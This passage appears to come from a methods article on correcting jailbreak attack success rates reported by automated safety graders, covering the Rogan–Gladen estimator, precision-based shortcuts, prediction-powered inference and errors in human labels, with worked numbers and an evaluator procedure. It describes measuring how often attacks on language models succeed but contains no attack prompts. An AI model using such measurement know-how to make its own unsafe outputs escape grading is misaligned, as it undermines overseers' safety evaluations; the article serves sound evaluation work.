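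A reported rate can also be nearly right by accident. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a rate of 5.6% on the same responses, closer to the true rate than Llama Guard 3's, but it detected only 13 of the 48 successful attacks. Its 45 false positives offset the 35 successes it missed. For a model that never complied, the classifier would still have given a rate of about 4.5%.

The estimator can return a negative number if the reported rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues cut off the lower end of their interval at 0 in such cases, so for a very robust model the upper end is the informative figure.

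If a request counts as a success when the grader flags any of several responses, the formula needs error rates per request rather than per response. In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 1% per response became 63% per request after 100 tries. Even if the grader never missed a request that truly succeeded, its J per request would be 0.37. After 1,000 tries, J would be almost 0, and no correction could recover the true rate.

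### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same method to re-rank attacks. The product is the share of all responses that the grader correctly flagged as harmful, so it removes false alarms but leaves out harmful responses that the grader missed.

Multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision works if the grader misses few successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier reported a 52.9% success rate on Gao's responses with a precision of 0.835. The product is 44.1%, close to the true rate of 45.3%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the product is 29%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 36%. Gao acknowledges that this shortcut doesn't correct for low sensitivity.

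Precision also changes with the attack's true success rate, so a value measured on one attack doesn't carry over to another. The table keeps the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity and specificity fixed and varies only how often the attack really succeeds.

| True rate | Reported rate | Reported × 0.835 | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 5% |
| 45.3% | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
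| 80% | 81.1% | 67.7% | 80% |

In the first row the classifier's precision is really 0.24, so multiplying by 0.835 leaves the rate more than three times too high.

The shortcut has an easy repair if people also label some of the responses that the grader did not flag. The true rate is

reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

Phi-3.5-mini left 380 responses unflagged, and 95 of them (25%) were harmful. The corrected attack success rate is 0.362 × 0.81 + 0.638 × 0.25, or 45%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lacks the data for this correction because people labelled only flagged responses. Its corrected ranking of attacks could therefore still be wrong if the grader missed more harm from some attacks than from others.

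### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

An ordinary confidence interval covers only the luck of which responses the grader saw. A corrected rate also depends on the luck of which responses people labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀] / J²

Here p is the reported rate from n graded responses, θ is the true rate, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful responses, and c is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

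Suppose Phi-3.5-mini grades 1,000 responses and people label a further 200, of which about 91 are harmful. The ordinary interval around the reported 36% is plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the true 45%. The interval around the corrected rate is plus or minus 12 points, or roughly 33% to 57%. Using Phi-3.5-mini to grade a million more responses would narrow this only to about plus or minus 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

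The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². The variance grows by a factor of 1.5 when J is 0.81, 3.7 when J is 0.52, and 37 when J is 0.165, as it is for Qwen2.5-7B.

To compute their full interval, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to the counts behind each error rate, so that a grader with no observed false alarms isn't treated as perfect. They tested the interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it.

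Splitting the labels by type of harm leaves few for each type. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 attempts, but only 19 were failed biology attempts. Their grader flagged none of these as successful, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate in biology still extends to 17%. The grader also missed about a third of the successful biology attacks. At that miss rate, a reported biology success rate of 30% could mean a true rate of 45% if there are no false positives, or 27% if the false-positive rate is 17%.

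People could instead label 200 random responses and report the share that are harmful. At a true rate of 45%, the margin is 7 points, compared with 12 points when the same number of labels is used to correct Phi-3.5-mini. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better, assuming unlimited grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above about 0.71 for the correction to do better at even one true rate. Even with a J of 0.9, it does better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. A robust model, whose true rate may be 1% or 2%, is outside that range.

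Tests on other tasks suggest that few graders meet the condition. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues tried met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to exam questions. Correcting the checker's verdicts saved human labels in 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none of the 56 on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample directly. Choi and colleagues assumed an ideal split of labels between right and wrong answers, which nobody can arrange before labelling, so the real savings would be smaller.

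### Using one model's error rates for another

An evaluator comparing ten models can measure the grader's errors on one and reuse the result to correct the other nine if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on all ten. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays correct under this condition even when the true attack success rate changes. But graders often make different errors on different models, and the correction then makes the comparison worse.

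Correcting one model's reported rate with another model's error rates can make a comparison less accurate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models with a true rate of 50% have reported rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting each rate with that model's own error rates gives 50% for both. If the evaluator uses the first model's error rates for both, the second model's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. This widens the gap between the models from 14 points to 23, although their true rates are equal.

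Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this in simulations and on real data. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other, and the grader's J was 0.3 on the weaker model. The shared correction worked when J was also 0.3 on the stronger model, but its bias grew steadily as the two values moved apart. At a difference of 0.3, it was further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison, and its confidence interval was less likely to contain the true gap.

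The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the models' final answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The shared correction applied the judges' error rates on Qwen 2.5 to both models.

| Gemma 3's estimated lead on biology, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
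|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ (described below) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral Large as judge, the 95% interval for the shared correction ran from −49 to −19, wrongly indicating that the worse model was better. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53, which left open which model was better. It was this wide because the judge's J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09.

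The uncorrected comparison already had the wrong sign. When the grader has the same error rates on both models, the false-alarm terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by J. For Mistral Large, the reported gap of −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. If J is positive, a shared correction can't change which model comes first. It can only make the gap look larger, so it doesn't help an evaluator who suspects the reported order is wrong.

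Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between them, and its interval as a warning sign. A small difference doesn't make it safe to use the same correction for both models. On the mathematics questions, the models were within 0.3 points of each other, and neither judge's J differed clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 and 6 points, with intervals that excluded zero. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is exactly 0.60 for both models. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

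Fiedler did not use safety data, and the effect could be larger or smaller for responses to attacks. But the condition that causes the effect is common in safety data, because safety graders' accuracy varies with both the target model and the attack.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without using the grader's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the same model's responses to the same attack. The evaluator subtracts the grader's rate on that sample from the human rate, then adds the difference to the grader's rate on all the other responses. If people call 90 of 200 responses harmful and the grader flags 72, the grader's rate is 9 percentage points too low, so a reported rate of 36.2% on the other responses becomes 45.2%.

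*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the method is valid because of how the evaluator draws the labelled sample, so it needs no assumption about how the grader makes mistakes. The method also never divides by J, so a poor grader can't make the result arbitrarily large.

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the grader counts:

true rate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate in the sample)

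Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ approaches 0 as the grader becomes useless, so that the estimate depends only on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the labelled responses come from the same population as the rest.

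Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones:

| Method | Phi-3.5-mini, true rate 45% | HarmBench classifier, true rate 45% | HarmBench classifier, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±12.2 | ±6.2 | ±6.8 |
| PPI | ±7.2 | ±5.2 | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | ±6.0 | ±4.6 | ±2.8 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | ±3.0 |

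With PPI++, the grader's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 60 extra human labels in the first column, 240 in the second and 40 in the third. A good grader saves a lot of work when about half the attacks succeed and very little when few do.

Even these savings may not appear in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used model graders to supplement a small sample of workers' ratings of AI output. The estimates were typically no more precise than those from the human ratings alone, and the intervals were wider at every sample size. It also found that a constant fitted to the human ratings, without a grader, matched the overall acceptance rate almost as well as a calibrated grader did. An accurate corrected average is therefore not evidence that the grader can tell good responses from bad.

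The main drawback of PPI is that every combination of model and attack needs its own labels. Ten models and five attacks, with 200 labels per combination, require 10,000 labels. An adjustment calculated for one attack can't be reused for another, because the adjustment depends on the true rate. Phi-3.5-mini's estimate is 9 points too low when the true rate is 45%, but its estimate would be 15% when the true rate is 5%, and adding 9 points would raise that to 24%.

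### Errors in the human labels

These methods all estimate the rate that human labellers would have reported if they had read everything, so the corrected rate includes any mistakes the labellers make.

Suppose human labelers miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is 45%, they report 43%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it is 5%, they report 9.25%, almost twice the true rate. At that lower rate, a perfect grader checked against their labels would appear to have a sensitivity of only 49%, because about half the responses they call harmful would be harmless.

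When the attack success rate is low, a second person should reread every response labelled harmful, which in this example means only 18 or 19 of 200. The second reader should also check a random sample of the responses labelled harmless, to find harmful ones that were mislabelled. Rereading only the cases where the grader and the first person disagree would miss the errors they share.

Latent class models estimate each labeller's error rate from patterns of agreement when no label is certain to be right. The simplest versions assume that labellers make mistakes independently. Safety graders share some mistakes, which breaks this assumption and can make the labels look more reliable than they are.

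### A procedure for evaluators

1. Define success in writing, and fix the grader, its instructions and its cutoff before looking at the results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one grader scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Error rates measured at one cutoff don't apply at another.
2. For each model and attack, draw a random sample of responses for people to label, including responses that the grader did not flag. If flagged responses are rare, sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group.
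3. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle disagreements by a rule chosen beforehand.
4. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each model and attack, with intervals.
5. Choose the estimator. PPI++ is the best default when the labels come from the same model and attack. If J is low or only a few percent of attacks succeed, the human labels alone will do about as well. Use Rogan–Gladen with borrowed error rates only after checking, on some labelled responses from the new model, that both sensitivity and specificity are similar.
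6. Calculate an interval that covers both the graded and the labelled responses. To compare two models, send both the same requests and calculate the interval for the difference directly. If there are several responses per request, resample whole requests, because responses to one request tend to resemble each other.
7. For a test that allows many tries, have people read several flagged responses per request, and estimate the error rates for whole requests.

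Evaluators should publish the reported and corrected rates side by side, with the name of the estimator and the interval. They should also publish the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each model and attack, so that readers can apply a different estimator. The results should also state how many responses people labelled, how the evaluators chose those responses, and how often the labellers agreed. If the interval for the difference between two models includes zero, evaluators should not rank them.
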